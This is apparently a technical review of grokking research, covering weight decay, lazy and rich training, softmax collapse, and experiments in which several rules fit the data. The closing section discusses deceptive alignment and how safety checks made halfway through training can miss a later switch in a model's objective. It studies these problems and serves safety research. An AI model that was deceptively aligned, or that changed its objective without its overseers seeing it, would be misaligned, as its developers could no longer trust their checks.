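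The network groks under plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the norm of its weights grows throughout. The same happens in a two-layer network that learns addition modulo 23 from 90% of the pairs. This is strong evidence that grokking doesn't require the weights to shrink. (*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal relationship between the weight norm and delayed generalisation as unclear.)

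Kumar and colleagues also ranked label patterns from easiest to hardest for the network's starting features to fit, then trained on one pattern at a time. The network generalised immediately on the easiest pattern, grokked on the 70th and never generalised on the 100th. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) concludes that grokking is a symptom of poor initialisation. On this view, starting in the rich regime, for example with smaller weights or larger targets, can remove the delay.

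The output scale $\alpha$ affects the endpoint as well as the timing. In the quadratic task, the final test loss is higher for larger $\alpha$, and in the limit of infinite $\alpha$ the network never leaves the lazy solution. But random networks with a larger $\alpha$ also produce larger outputs, which changes the prior over real-valued functions, so this result doesn't refute the long-run claim. Testing the claim here would require comparing the final networks at each $\alpha$ with the posterior for that $\alpha$, which Kumar and colleagues didn't do.

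### Early and late preferences among perfect fits

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a similar change can be sharp. An *implicit bias* is a training method's tendency to reach some perfect fits rather than others. The proof concerns *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. The starting weights are a large number $\alpha$ times a fixed vector, which is chosen so that the initial output is zero, and the weight decay $\lambda$ is small.

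At first, weight decay shrinks the weights without turning them much, so their scale after time $t$ is about $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$. While this scale is large, a tiny change in direction is enough to fit the data, and the network behaves like a linear model on its starting features. The lazy phase ends when the scale falls to around 1, at

$$t \approx \frac{\ln\alpha}{\lambda}.$$

With $\alpha=100$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, this is about 46,000 units of time. In the limit of large $\alpha$, the network is still at the lazy solution at 99% of this time. By 101%, it is close to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the size of the weights while fitting the data, though this point need not be the global minimum.

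Their simplest example is a linear classifier whose weight on input $k$ is $u_k^2-v_k^2$, with every $u_k$ and $v_k$ starting at $\alpha$. Training is biased early on towards classifiers with a small sum of squared weights, and later towards those with a small sum of absolute values, which tend to use few inputs. When only three of 100,000 inputs mattered, a model trained on 256 examples grokked. Lyu and colleagues then chose a task that suited the early bias. Test accuracy quickly reached 100% but much later dropped to nearly 50%, a reversal they call *misgrokking*.

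Each preference corresponds to a Bayesian prior. If $u_k$ and $v_k$ vary around a large $\alpha$ by small Gaussian amounts, the classifier's weights are approximately Gaussian, and the most probable fit is the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. Far from the start, the penalty on $u_k^2+v_k^2$ acts like a penalty on the weights' absolute values, which corresponds to a Laplace prior. Training therefore moves this model from the most probable fit under the first prior to the most probable fit under the second. Misgrokking shows that the second prior can be worse for the task.

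Lyu and colleagues' networks still grokked on modular addition without weight decay, but they did so gradually, and generalising could take exponentially longer than fitting the training data. This agrees with Boursier and colleagues' view that weight decay can trigger or speed up the move from lazy to rich training.

### Slingshots

Power and colleagues' unregularised run used an adaptive optimiser. Because such an optimiser divides each gradient by its typical size, its steps can remain large even after a network has fitted its data and the gradients are tiny. Thilak and Littwin (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, found that training with such optimisers can alternate between stable and unstable periods very late in a run, while the norm of the last layer's weights goes through repeated cycles. They call these events slingshots. Without explicit regularisation, their networks grokked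 almost only when a slingshot began. They say they know of no optimisation theory that predicts the effect.

Slingshots may explain grokking in some runs with adaptive optimisers, but they can't be necessary for it, because Kumar and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues observed grokking under plain gradient descent. If an unregularised network never generalised without a slingshot, the choice of optimiser would affect whether the network generalises as well as when. But without regularisation, there is no proper posterior over the weights to compare with.

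It is also hard to tell whether a network will never generalize or just has not done so yet. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* trained five copies of a two-layer network on addition modulo 97 that differed only in their random seeds. Four reached 99% accuracy on the held-out pairs after 22,000, 28,000, 34,000 and 212,000 steps, and the fifth had not reached it when training ended at step 400,000. If training had ended at step 100,000, two networks would have appeared to fail instead of one.

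### Rounding errors that stop training

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trace some failures to generalise to rounding in computer arithmetic. A classifier usually turns its logits into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose the right answer's logit is 17 higher than a wrong answer's. If the exponentials are scaled so that the right answer's is 1, the wrong answer's is $e^{-17}$, or about 0.00000004, and single-precision arithmetic rounds their sum to exactly 1. If every wrong answer is this far behind, the computed probability of the right answer is 1 and the loss is 0, so the example no longer contributes to the gradient. Prieto and colleagues call this *softmax collapse*.

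Once a homogeneous network gets every training example right, a step along its weight vector lowers the loss only by enlarging the logits, without changing any of its answers. Prieto and colleagues found that unregularised training tends to follow this direction, and that removing this component from the gradient makes networks generalise much sooner. Weight decay also limits the growth of the logits, so it has a role in grokking separate from any preference for simpler functions.

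They then tested whether avoiding collapse was enough to produce grokking. They replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly, and networks grokked on the common tasks without any regularisation. This changes the loss, and therefore the likelihood, so runs with and without the replacement have different posteriors. Their other intervention, computing softmax in double precision, keeps the posterior the same. It delays the collapse because the gap between logits has to reach about 37 instead of 17, and the networks reached higher test performance before they stopped improving.

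Numerical precision therefore affects where training ends, although it isn't part of the data, the prior or the likelihood. Taken literally, this contradicts the long-run claim for unregularised training in single precision. But the contradiction is narrow. The network stops changing only where the computer rounds a small gradient to zero, which is little evidence of where the same training would lead in exact arithmetic.

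### A late jump in accuracy from a steady fall in error

Delayed generalisation can occur even in models with no features to learn. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) studies linear networks that learn a linear target from Gaussian inputs. The outputs are real numbers, so the paper counts a prediction as correct when its error is below a small threshold. It shows that a sudden rise in accuracy can be an artefact of this measure.

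A model with two weights is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose both weights start with an error of 1. The training inputs have variance 1 in the first direction but only 0.00001 in the second, while the test inputs have variance 1 in both. Gradient descent shrinks each weight's error at a rate proportional to the training variance in its direction, so with time $t$ in suitable units, the two errors are $e^{-t}$ and $e^{-0.00001t}$. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 0.01 of the target.

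By time 10, the first weight is almost exact and the second has barely moved. The training inputs hardly vary in the second direction, so the typical error on the training data is about 0.003, and 99.8% of the training predictions count as correct. On test inputs, the typical error is still about 1.

| Time | Typical test error | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.37 | 2.2% |
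| 200,000 | 0.14 | 5.9% |
| 300,000 | 0.050 | 16% |
| 400,000 | 0.018 | 41% |
| 500,000 | 0.0067 | 86% |
| 600,000 | 0.0025 | 99.99% |

The test error falls by the same factor, about 2.7, every 100,000 units of time. It keeps falling at that rate between times 300,000 and 500,000, while accuracy rises from 16% to 86%. With a tolerance of 1 instead of 0.01, accuracy would already be 68% at time 10 and 99% at time 100,000. Directions with very little training variance are common when a data set has nearly as many features as examples, which is also when Levi and colleagues find long delays.

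As examples are added, a posterior with a Gaussian prior and noisy labels would also determine the first weight long before the second, because it takes 100,000 times as many examples to get the same amount of information about the second. This example supports a weak form of the time-as-data claim, that more training and more data determine the weights in the same order. However, the error shrinks exponentially with training time but only as a power of the number of examples.

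### Linear classifiers without an error threshold

The threshold can't be the whole explanation, because some linear classifiers also generalise late when accuracy only measures whether the predicted class is right. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) describes a model in which one core feature always reveals the class but has a small size $\varepsilon$, and $d$ nuisance features are pure noise. The model's weight on the core feature is a product $uv$, and its weights on the nuisance features form a vector $w$. With $\theta=\varepsilon uv$, the test accuracy is exactly $\Phi(\theta/\lVert w\rVert)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

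Suppose there are 400 examples and 360 nuisance features. The nuisance weights soon fit most of the labels through chance correlations, while $\theta$ grows slowly towards 1 because its gradient is proportional to both $\varepsilon$ and $\theta$. As $\theta$ grows, the nuisance weights shrink, and their norm is about $3(1-\theta)$. The test accuracy is therefore only about 69% when $\theta$ is 0.6, and it doesn't reach 95% until $\theta$ is about 0.83.

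With $\varepsilon=0.01$, no weight decay and a starting $\theta$ of 0.01, the formula predicts 95% accuracy after about 3,100 units of time. Starting at 0.001 raises the time to about 4,250. The starting value doesn't affect the endpoint, because this model has a single best solution when there are fewer nuisance features than examples, but weight decay does. A decay of 0.001 drives $\theta$ to zero, so the model never generalises, and a weaker decay makes the delay longer than it would be with none. Truong and colleagues proposed the opposite relationship, in which stronger decay shortens the delay.

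When there are clearly more nuisance features than examples, the nuisance weights can fit every training label, and test accuracy ends at chance. A Gaussian prior on the weights favours small norms, so it would favour the same outcome. With 400 examples, 800 nuisance features and $\varepsilon=0.01$, fitting the labels with the nuisance features requires a squared norm of about 1, while using the core feature fully requires a squared norm of at least 200. Ending at chance is therefore not evidence against posterior sampling here.

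Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, find a different slow quantity. They train a linear classifier by plain gradient descent on classes that a boundary through the origin can separate. The model also has an adjustable constant $b$, which shifts the boundary away from the origin by $|b|/\lVert w\rVert$. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the gradient. If most of them belong to one class, $b$ settles at a nonzero value. The norm of $w$ keeps growing, but only like $\ln t$, so the shift at step 1,000 does not halve until about step 1,000,000. The boundary converges to the same place from any starting weights, so they affect only the timing.

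*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes another solvable classifier that groks. It does so when the data are close to the point where a flat boundary can no longer separate the classes, and it needs no regularisation, slingshots or rounding errors. These models show that a plateau followed by a jump isn't enough to infer that a network has switched from one solution to another. For modular addition, the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found inside the network is better evidence of a switch.

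### Output scale and layer normalisation in transformers

Kumar and colleagues also tuned the delay in Nanda and colleagues' transformer by changing $\alpha$, but this experiment is harder to interpret than the ones with plain gradient descent. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, point out that AdamW rescales the gradient, which largely cancels the effect of $\alpha$ on the step size. Dividing the learning rate by $\alpha^2$, which is meant to keep the steps comparable, therefore makes them unequal. It also changes the weight decay, because common implementations multiply the decay by the learning rate. At $\alpha=0.5$, the learning rate and the effective weight decay are both four times as large as at $\alpha=1$.

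With this rule for the learning rate, Singh and colleagues reproduced the original trend, in which a larger $\alpha$ delays generalisation. When they held the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed. They conclude that $\alpha$ acts like an inverse temperature in the softmax at a fixed learning rate, and that the original trend came from the learning rate and weight decay.

The same problem may affect another of Kumar and colleagues' results. Their transformer grokked with $\alpha=0.5$ and a weight decay of 1, and raising the weight decay to 5 removed the delay. Raising $\alpha$ to 1.4 then brought the delay back, which they attribute to laziness. If they again divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$, the weights in the three runs shrank per step in proportion to 4, 20 and 2.6. A delay that depends only on how fast the weights shrink would also disappear in the second run and return in the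 third.

Kumar and colleagues found that the transformer's loss departs quickly from its linear approximation, and they call the lazy-to-rich transition sufficient but not necessary for delayed generalisation. Singh and colleagues found that the transformer's features keep changing throughout training, so it doesn't seem to have a distinct lazy phase. The lazy-to-rich account is therefore well supported for two-layer networks trained with plain gradient descent, but not for the transformers people most often use to study grokking.

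Singh and colleagues also added *layer normalisation*, which rescales a list of activations to a standard mean and spread. Normalising the inputs to the transformer's feed-forward block (the part after attention) shortened the delay most, while normalising all the inputs to attention helped only slightly. They then measured how much the training loss of an ordinary transformer rises when the feed-forward inputs are rescaled to a standard size but keep their direction. With this rescaling, the loss was high while the network was memorising and fell as it generalised, which suggests that the memorising solution depends on the size of these inputs.

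The main variants all ended with the same kind of periodic structure in their weights, so the position of the normalisation affected only the timing. A variant that normalised only the inputs to attention's queries and keys had not generalised after 10,000 epochs, and it is unclear whether longer training would have changed that. Even if a variant had ended with a different structure, that wouldn't contradict the long-run claim, because changing the architecture changes the prior.

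### Tests that hold the posterior fixed

A Bayesian can reply to the experiments on initialisation in a similar way, since larger starting weights may change the prior over functions. If a network with large starting weights memorises and one with small starting weights generalises, each could be a fair sample from its own posterior. To answer this objection, an experiment has to change the dynamics without changing the posterior.

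One experiment by Lyu and colleagues tests the long-run claim. They trained two-layer networks by plain gradient descent on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97, and varied only the scale $\alpha$ of the starting weights, from 1 to 100. The loss and weight decay stayed the same, so the posterior they define did too. Larger starting weights delayed generalisation, but the networks still generalised. Lyu and colleagues also prove that, for a model that fills in the missing entries of a simple table of numbers, training on enough entries converges to a best solution close to the true table, however large $\alpha$ is.

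In these cases, a network's starting point affects when it reaches its endpoint but not what that endpoint is, as the long-run claim requires. This support is limited because experiments without noise can't show whether networks would reach different functions in the proportions that a posterior predicts. The endpoint also sometimes depends on the starting point, as it did for Varma and colleagues' networks near the critical dataset size.

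The output scale $\alpha$ is a cleaner test of the first-fit claim than the size of the weights. Changing $\alpha$ only rescales the logits, so in any architecture it leaves the prior over classifications unchanged and, with an all-or-nothing likelihood, the posterior too. Kumar and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on images of the digits 0–9 and in the modular addition transformer. Test performance improved almost together with training performance when $\alpha$ was small, but long afterwards when $\alpha$ was larger.

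On modular addition, therefore, when a network first fits its training data, it computes something close to the rule at one setting of $\alpha$ and a memorising table at another, although the posterior over tables is the same. The first-fit claim must be false for at least one setting. This holds even if Singh and colleagues are right that the learning rate caused the difference, because the learning rate isn't part of the posterior either.

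A defender of the first-fit claim could use a graded likelihood, under which $\alpha$ matters because it changes how confident each network is. But Mingard and colleagues used the all-or-nothing likelihood in their main comparisons, and the output scale is a counterexample for that version. The close agreement they found between SGD and the posterior may therefore hold only for some training settings. Repeating their count of functions at several output scales would show how wide that range of settings is.

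## Experiments in which several rules fit the training data

Modular addition has only one natural rule, so it can't show how training chooses between rules. In many practical tasks, several rules fit the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on new data from the same source. A few groups have built small tasks to allow several rules, and the sampling claim gives more specific predictions for these tasks than for modular addition.

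### What a posterior predicts

If two functions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, both fit every training example, their posterior odds under the all-or-nothing likelihood are just their prior odds:

$$\frac{P_B(f_1|S)}{P_B(f_2|S)} = \frac{P(f_1)}{P(f_2)} .$$

If $f_1$ has three times the prior mass of $f_2$, three times as many training runs should end at $f_1$ as at $f_2$. Changing the optimiser, the learning rate or the order of the examples should not change this ratio. Adding examples that both functions get right should not change it either, although the new examples would rule out other functions. A different architecture or initial distribution could change the ratio.

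*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) reaches the same conclusion that if training samples from the posterior, it can favour one low-loss solution over another only if that solution takes up more of parameter space. The paper says that real networks probably don't sample exactly from the posterior, and gives a more realistic version of the claim, which requires only that the optimiser select low-loss weights reasonably fairly relative to the prior.

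Stable proportions are not enough to confirm that training samples from the posterior. A training method that starts from independent random weights has a fixed probability of reaching each rule, so the proportions stabilise over many runs whether or not they match the prior. It is more informative to test whether the proportions match a separate estimate of prior mass and whether they stay the same with a different optimiser. Either test needs many runs, and *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) points out that researchers usually report grokking from single runs.

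### Two multiplication tables that agree on half their cells

In *Ambiguous out-of-distribution generalization on an algorithmic task* (2025), Wilson Wu and Louis Jaburi trained networks on tables that two different rules could complete. Each rule is a *group* operation, which combines any two elements of a set into a third, as addition modulo 97 does.

Their main example uses two groups. The first, $S_5$, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Half of these are even, meaning they take an even number of swaps. Each of the others is an even rearrangement combined with one fixed swap, so every element consists of an even part and a bit that records whether the swap is present. To multiply two elements, one adds the bits and combines the even parts, but if the left element contains the swap, one first relabels two of the objects in the right element's even part. The second group,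 $A_5\times\mathbb{Z}_2$, has the same elements, which are multiplied in the same way but without the relabelling.

The two tables therefore agree on all 7,200 pairs whose left element has no swap, and on another 720 pairs where the relabelling changes nothing. These 7,920 pairs, 55% of the table, were the training set. On the remaining 6,480 pairs, the two rules give different answers.

Wu and Jaburi trained 100 networks with one hidden layer that differed only in their initial weights. About 4% learned $S_5$, about 6% learned $A_5\times\mathbb{Z}_2$, and about 90% learned neither. These are too few successes to show whether training favors one group over the other. If both were equally likely, ten successes would split four to six or more unevenly about 75% of the time.

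A pair of smaller groups allowed a much bigger experiment. $S_4$ consists of the 24 rearrangements of four objects, and $A_4\times\mathbb{Z}_2$ is the version without relabelling. Of 10,000 networks, 6.5% learned $S_4$, 0.5% learned $A_4\times\mathbb{Z}_2$ and 93% learned neither. Networks therefore learned $S_4$ about 13 times as often as $A_4\times\mathbb{Z}_2$, and sampling error would put the true ratio roughly between 10 and 17.

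The networks that learned neither group did more than store their training pairs. When Wu and Jaburi trained on a random 60% of the agreed $S_5$ pairs, the networks always got the other agreed pairs right, so they had generalised across the part of the table where the rules agree. Their answers elsewhere varied widely and were generally not a mixture of the two groups. A posterior could behave this way because, as with the memorising tables for addition, the roughly $10^{331}$ tables that fit the smaller groups' 336 agreed pairs could together hold 93% of its mass even if each held far less than $S_4$.

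### What predicts the winner

Wu and Jaburi looked for a measure of simplicity that would predict which group a network learns. When one group was commutative ($ab=ba$) and the other was not, and their multiplication tables agreed on 75% of entries, the networks learned only the commutative one. Wu and Jaburi find this intuitive but warn that it may be a coincidence. With two commutative groups of 100 elements, the networks learned neither, possibly because some answers appeared more often than others among the pairs on which the groups agreed.

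They also tried a measure based on a group's *irreducible representations*, the basic blocks for describing it with matrices. The measure raises each block's dimension to a power above 2 and adds up the results, and a lower total should mean a simpler group. It didn't work in their limited tests, and it ranks two groups from the larger experiment in the wrong order. $S_4$ has blocks of dimension 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, while $A_4\times\mathbb{Z}_2$ has six of dimension 1 and two of dimension 3. With a power of 2.5, the totals are 38.8 and 37.2, so $A_4\times\mathbb{Z}_2$ should be simpler, but the networks learned it 13 times less often than $S_4$.

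Trained networks that learned $S_4$ tended to have a lower training loss, weight norm and estimated local learning coefficient (LLC). Those that learned $A_4\times\mathbb{Z}_2$ tended to have a higher loss and LLC, though both were still lower than was typical of networks that learned neither group. One would expect this order if training favored solutions with lower free energy. But loss and LLC were highly correlated across the networks, so Wu and Jaburi could not tell whether training favored solutions with more volume or solutions with efficient circuits. Some networks also had a low loss and LLC without having learned either group, perhaps because they had learned some other simple table.

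The size of the LLC difference matters as well as its direction. With 336 training pairs, the term $\lambda\ln n$ adds 5.8 to the free energy for each unit of LLC. If the two solutions fit equally well and the remaining terms cancel, a ratio of 13 to 1 corresponds to an LLC difference of only 0.44. A difference of 3 would make $S_4$ about 38 million times as probable, so a posterior sampler would almost never return the other group. A large gap in the true LLC would therefore be evidence against posterior sampling here, even though it would correctly favor $S_4$. Current LLC estimates depend too much on the settings of the sampler used to compute them to resolve a difference of half a unit.

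### When a run commits to a rule

Wu and Jaburi used the whole training set in every step, so strictly speaking the initial weights fixed each outcome. They tested when an outcome became robust by saving copies of a network at regular intervals, adding a little Gaussian noise to each copy's weights, and resuming training. They count a run as committed once this noise no longer changes which rule it learns.

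A run's outcome became fixed some time after training started, but well before the network's answers on the disputed pairs showed what it would be. In one run, the network moved briefly towards $A_5\times\mathbb{Z}_2$ around epoch 600 and became more sensitive to noise, then moved back towards $S_5$. Once a network had learned either group, its answers stopped changing. Networks that learned neither often kept changing their answers on the disputed pairs late in training, though many of them also settled.

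Runs that commit early to one rule could still divide among the rules as the posterior predicts. This would happen if the share of starting points that lead to each rule roughly matched that rule's prior mass, as Mingard and colleagues argue it should when volumes differ greatly. The match would then come from the sizes of the basins of attraction. A single run that sampled the posterior over time would keep moving between the rules, and these runs didn't.

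Another of Wu and Jaburi's experiments comes close to the equilibrium test that compares different starting points. They first trained networks on a random sample of the whole $S_5$ table, from which the networks reliably learned that group, and then switched them to the ambiguous training set. About 7% of the networks partly lost $S_5$ while still getting every pair on which the two groups agree right, and a few of those later relearned it. Among networks that started from $A_5\times\mathbb{Z}_2$ instead, about 8% partly lost that group.

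After training on the ambiguous pairs, about 93% of the networks that started out computing $S_5$ still did so, compared with 4% of those that started from random weights. At equilibrium the two figures would be about the same, so this is strong evidence that training of this length does not reach equilibrium. The long-run claim could still hold on a much longer time scale, but then the proportions seen after ordinary training would be little evidence for or against it.

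### Counting brackets or nesting them

The choice between rules also varies in transformers on a task that looks more like language. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced the task, and *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results. A network reads a sequence of up to 40 brackets and answers true or false. In the training data, the true sequences are properly nested, like (()), and the false ones have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking that the two numbers are equal or by checking that the brackets nest.

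The two rules disagree on sequences such as `)(`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but closes a bracket before opening it. Li and colleagues tested 270 transformers on 1,000 such sequences. The networks had one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer, and were trained with one of three strengths of weight decay. The researchers trained each combination with every pairing of five sets of initial weights and three orders of the training data. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new sequences of the kind it had trained on.

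| Layers | Networks | Accepted every disputed sequence (counting) | Rejected at least 90% (close to nesting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Most of the deeper networks fell between the two rules, and only three networks rejected every disputed sequence. Another 12 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, answered the disputed sequences according to whether the first bracket was an opening one. They can't have used that shortcut on ordinary sequences, since it gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training, when many one-layer networks seem to pass through a similar phase. All the one-layer networks trained with weight decay learned to count.

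The number of attention heads made no significant difference. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards nesting but one- and three-layer networks towards counting, so it doesn't favour the same rule as the simpler one in every architecture. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, all came closer to nesting than to counting.

These effects are all consistent with sampling from a posterior, because the architecture and the weight decay both help to define the prior. But they are weak evidence for sampling, because nobody calculated in advance which rule each prior should favour, and a defender of the sampling claim could have explained the opposite pattern equally well.

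Variation within one combination of settings is more relevant, since the prior stays the same. When only the initial weights or only the data order changed, the share of disputed sequences that a network rejected sometimes changed by more than 90 percentage points. The two factors had about equal influence. This is also compatible with sampling from a posterior, provided that neither factor consistently favours a rule. If one data order led to nesting from most initial weights and another led to counting, the outcome would depend on data order, which doesn't affect the posterior.

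*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports a test of this sort on 278 models that differed only in their initial weights and data order. After further training on a second task, some models generalised to a different kind of input and others did not, although they did equally well on ordinary examples. The researchers then took ten runs and combined the initial weights of each with the data orders of the others. A run's original score didn't predict how its initial weights would do with other data orders, or how its data order would do with other initial weights. Independent draws from a distribution would give this result, but any process that is very sensitive to both factors would also give it.

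The same paper found that the second stage of training usually didn't undo the effects of the first. The first stage's random seed mattered much more than the second's, except for models near the boundary between success and failure. If the second stage sampled from one posterior shared by all the models, the first stage's seed would not matter. A Bayesian could treat each pretrained model as having its own prior, but then the prior from random initialisation would no longer explain how the final model generalises.

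The bracket experiments have two limits as tests of how often networks learn each rule. Each combination of settings has only 15 runs, so if five of them learned one rule, the true probability could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Many networks were also still changing when training ended, and by the researchers' criterion only 53% had settled close to either rule. Those that settled on nesting often did so long after they had mastered ordinary sequences, which resembles grokking. The proportions when the networks first fit the data would therefore differ from those at the end of training, and no single posterior could match both.

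### The same rule with different weights

Some experiments change how training proceeds and then compare the networks' internals. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks with the same architecture, data and regularisation but multiplied the initial weights by different factors. Large factors produced grokking, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Small factors produced what Manning-Coe and colleagues call steady learning, without a long delay.

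One task was addition modulo 113, with 70% of the pairs used for training. Both kinds of network learned waves, with each neuron concentrated on about one frequency. The other task was to classify pictures of a 16-by-16 grid of tiny magnets as ordered or disordered. A network can do this from the *magnetisation*, the sum of all the magnets' directions, or from the *energy*, which depends on how many neighbouring pairs point in opposite directions. Both kinds of network used the energy.

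That agreement is weak evidence about how training chooses among rules. Networks in earlier work had learned a mixture of the two quantities, so Manning-Coe and colleagues added ordered pictures with unusually low magnetisation, which can be classified correctly only by their energy. These pictures made the comparison cleaner but removed the ambiguity over which rule fits. Without them, the same experiment could have tested whether grokking and steady learning reach the two rules in the same proportions.

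The networks did differ in how many weights they needed. Manning-Coe and colleagues measured how many of the smallest weights they could set to zero before accuracy dropped. On addition, steadily trained networks could be pruned further when their initial weights were smaller, but grokked networks showed no such trend. With small initial weights and ten times the usual weight decay, pruning 95% of the weights reduced accuracy by only 5%. In that extreme case, though, the wave structure was breaking down, so "the same features" is no longer a good description.

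The advantage also disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200. A posterior doesn't depend on batch size, so this is evidence against the idea that training samples *weights* from a posterior. It isn't evidence against the claim that training samples functions from one, because all the networks that succeeded at addition compute nearly the same function.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) got a similar result by changing the learning rule. On addition modulo 31, an ordinary network trained with Adam effectively used about 154 of the 256 neurons in its first hidden layer. When they rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same size, the number rose to 254. Both networks used the same wave algorithm, and their test accuracies were 99.8% and 97.6% respectively. The number of neurons used varied little between random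 seeds.

The ordinary network looks less like a random draw after grokking than before. If every neuron's 256 outgoing weights were independent Gaussian numbers, the effective count would be above 255. The count was still about 255 when the network first fitted its training pairs, but it fell to between 151 and 172 by the time test accuracy reached 95%. The rescaled network solved the task with nearly all its neurons, so the data don't require such concentration, and a posterior with a Gaussian prior would probably not produce it.

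Not every learning rule in Sager and colleagues' study led to grokking. All the networks fitted the training pairs, but some never generalised during the experiment. This counts against the sampling claim for at least some of the rules. But several of them replace the true gradient with something else, and the claim was only about SGD and its close relatives.

### Measuring the prior mass of each rule

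Neither the group experiments nor the bracket experiments varied the optimiser or included a separate estimate of each rule's prior mass. Without that estimate, the 13 to 1 ratio for $S_4$ can't confirm or refute the sampling claim, because a defender can infer that the rules' prior masses have the same ratio.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) uses rejection sampling to estimate the volume of weights that fit a training set. This works for a handful of examples with two possible labels. For the $S_4$ task, with 336 training pairs and 24 possible answers, guessing each answer independently would fit all the pairs about once in $10^{464}$ draws.

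The entropy sampling that Zhang and colleagues used on modular addition is more promising, because the 10,000 networks trained on the smaller groups had only about 4,000 weights each, far fewer than the networks in that study. A sampler could estimate the volume of weights that compute each of the two tables by recording training loss together with accuracy on the disputed pairs under each table. It would have to use the prior from random initialisation instead of a flat one. It would also have to cover the whole weight space, not just the region around one trained network, because networks that compute the same table may lie in many separate regions.

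Of the roughly 700 networks that learned either group, about 50 learned the less common one, a ratio of about 13 to 1. If the volumes had the same ratio, and another optimiser gave the same proportions of trained networks, that would be the best evidence so far that training samples rules as a posterior would. A volume ratio of a million to one would refute the claim for this task, because sampling from the posterior would then almost never produce the less common group.

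## What a network's behaviour at the stopping point says about its objective

A network's *objective* is what its behaviour is organised to achieve, including in situations that training did not test. Suppose a delivery robot trains only in buildings where the loading dock is at the north end. A robot that heads for the dock and a robot that heads north behave identically in these buildings, but they go in opposite directions in a building with its dock at the south end.

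Grokking experiments show what function a network has learned, but they can't show directly how a network comes to have one objective instead of another. A network trained on modular addition gives an answer for each pair of numbers, and researchers can check every one, but it doesn't choose actions for the sake of their results. The experiments bear on objectives only by analogy. The memorising and generalising solutions agree on the training pairs, as the two robots agree in the training buildings, and training can replace one solution with the other. The analogy is weakest for testing, because held-out pairs expose a memorising network at once, but a held-out building by the same architect would probably have its dock at the north end too.

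### Checks made halfway through training

A 2022 post on the Alignment Forum uses diagrams to show how training might build up a network's components. In one diagram, an early component A helps component C form, an early component B helps D form, and C and D exclude each other. If C makes the model accept correction by its operators and D makes it deceptively aligned, finding one of them late in training is a reliable sign of how the final model will behave. The post adds that a slow, grokking-like path might lead from one of these apparent end states to the other, but that training stops before the network follows it.

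In another diagram, some runs again have C and others have D, until a later component E forms and destroys both. Any safety property that depended on C would look stable until E appeared.

These two diagrams could describe the same process stopped at different points. If Power and colleagues had stopped their division run at step 10,000, memorising would have looked like its final state. A check that finds C halfway through training may therefore be right about the model that its developers release and wrong about a copy that someone trains for longer. If E always forms before training ends, the halfway check is useless for anything that depended on C. In that case, though, different runs end up alike, so examining one final model thoroughly also provides information about the others.

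The post distinguishes two questions that the phrase "path dependence" conflates: how well the halfway model predicts the final one, and how well one run predicts another. It leaves open whether one kind of prediction fails where the other succeeds. This happens on modular addition, if one looks only at the network's answers. Accuracy halfway along the plateau predicts final accuracy poorly, but different runs end with the same table of answers. Progress measures can reveal the coming change inside the network, but only to someone who already knows the finished algorithm.

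Several commenters objected to treating path dependence as a single fact about the world. One pointed out that it probably varies between training methods, and that low path dependence is hard to establish because it requires two models to be equivalent on nearly all inputs. Another offered to bet that current architectures have almost none. In response, someone trained a two-layer network, 500 neurons wide, with a penalty on the weights' absolute values for about 100 steps, then removed the penalty. The network kept an unusual decision boundary for at least 5,000 more steps. The person offering the bet accepted that a deliberate nudge can do this, but wouldn't call it path dependence if ordinary random starts nearly always lead to the same result.

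That distinction matters for safety because developers need to know the effect of deliberate nudges to steer a model, but the effect of random starts to predict an ordinary training run. The example is weak evidence about final states because grokking can take far longer than 5,000 steps.

In reinforcement learning, a model's actions help determine its later training data, so early behaviour could reinforce itself. The posterior in the sampling claim is defined for a fixed training set. If two agents collect different data because of their early habits, they don't share a posterior.

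### Four premises

The argument from grokking to objectives needs four premises:

1. Two internal solutions with different objectives give the same behaviour in training.
2. Training continues long after that behaviour has stopped improving.
3. Some pressure still favours one of the solutions.
4. The switch to that solution is complete before training stops.

If all four hold, the model ends up with whichever objective the pressure favours, good or bad. If the first holds but another fails, the model may keep the objective it learned first.

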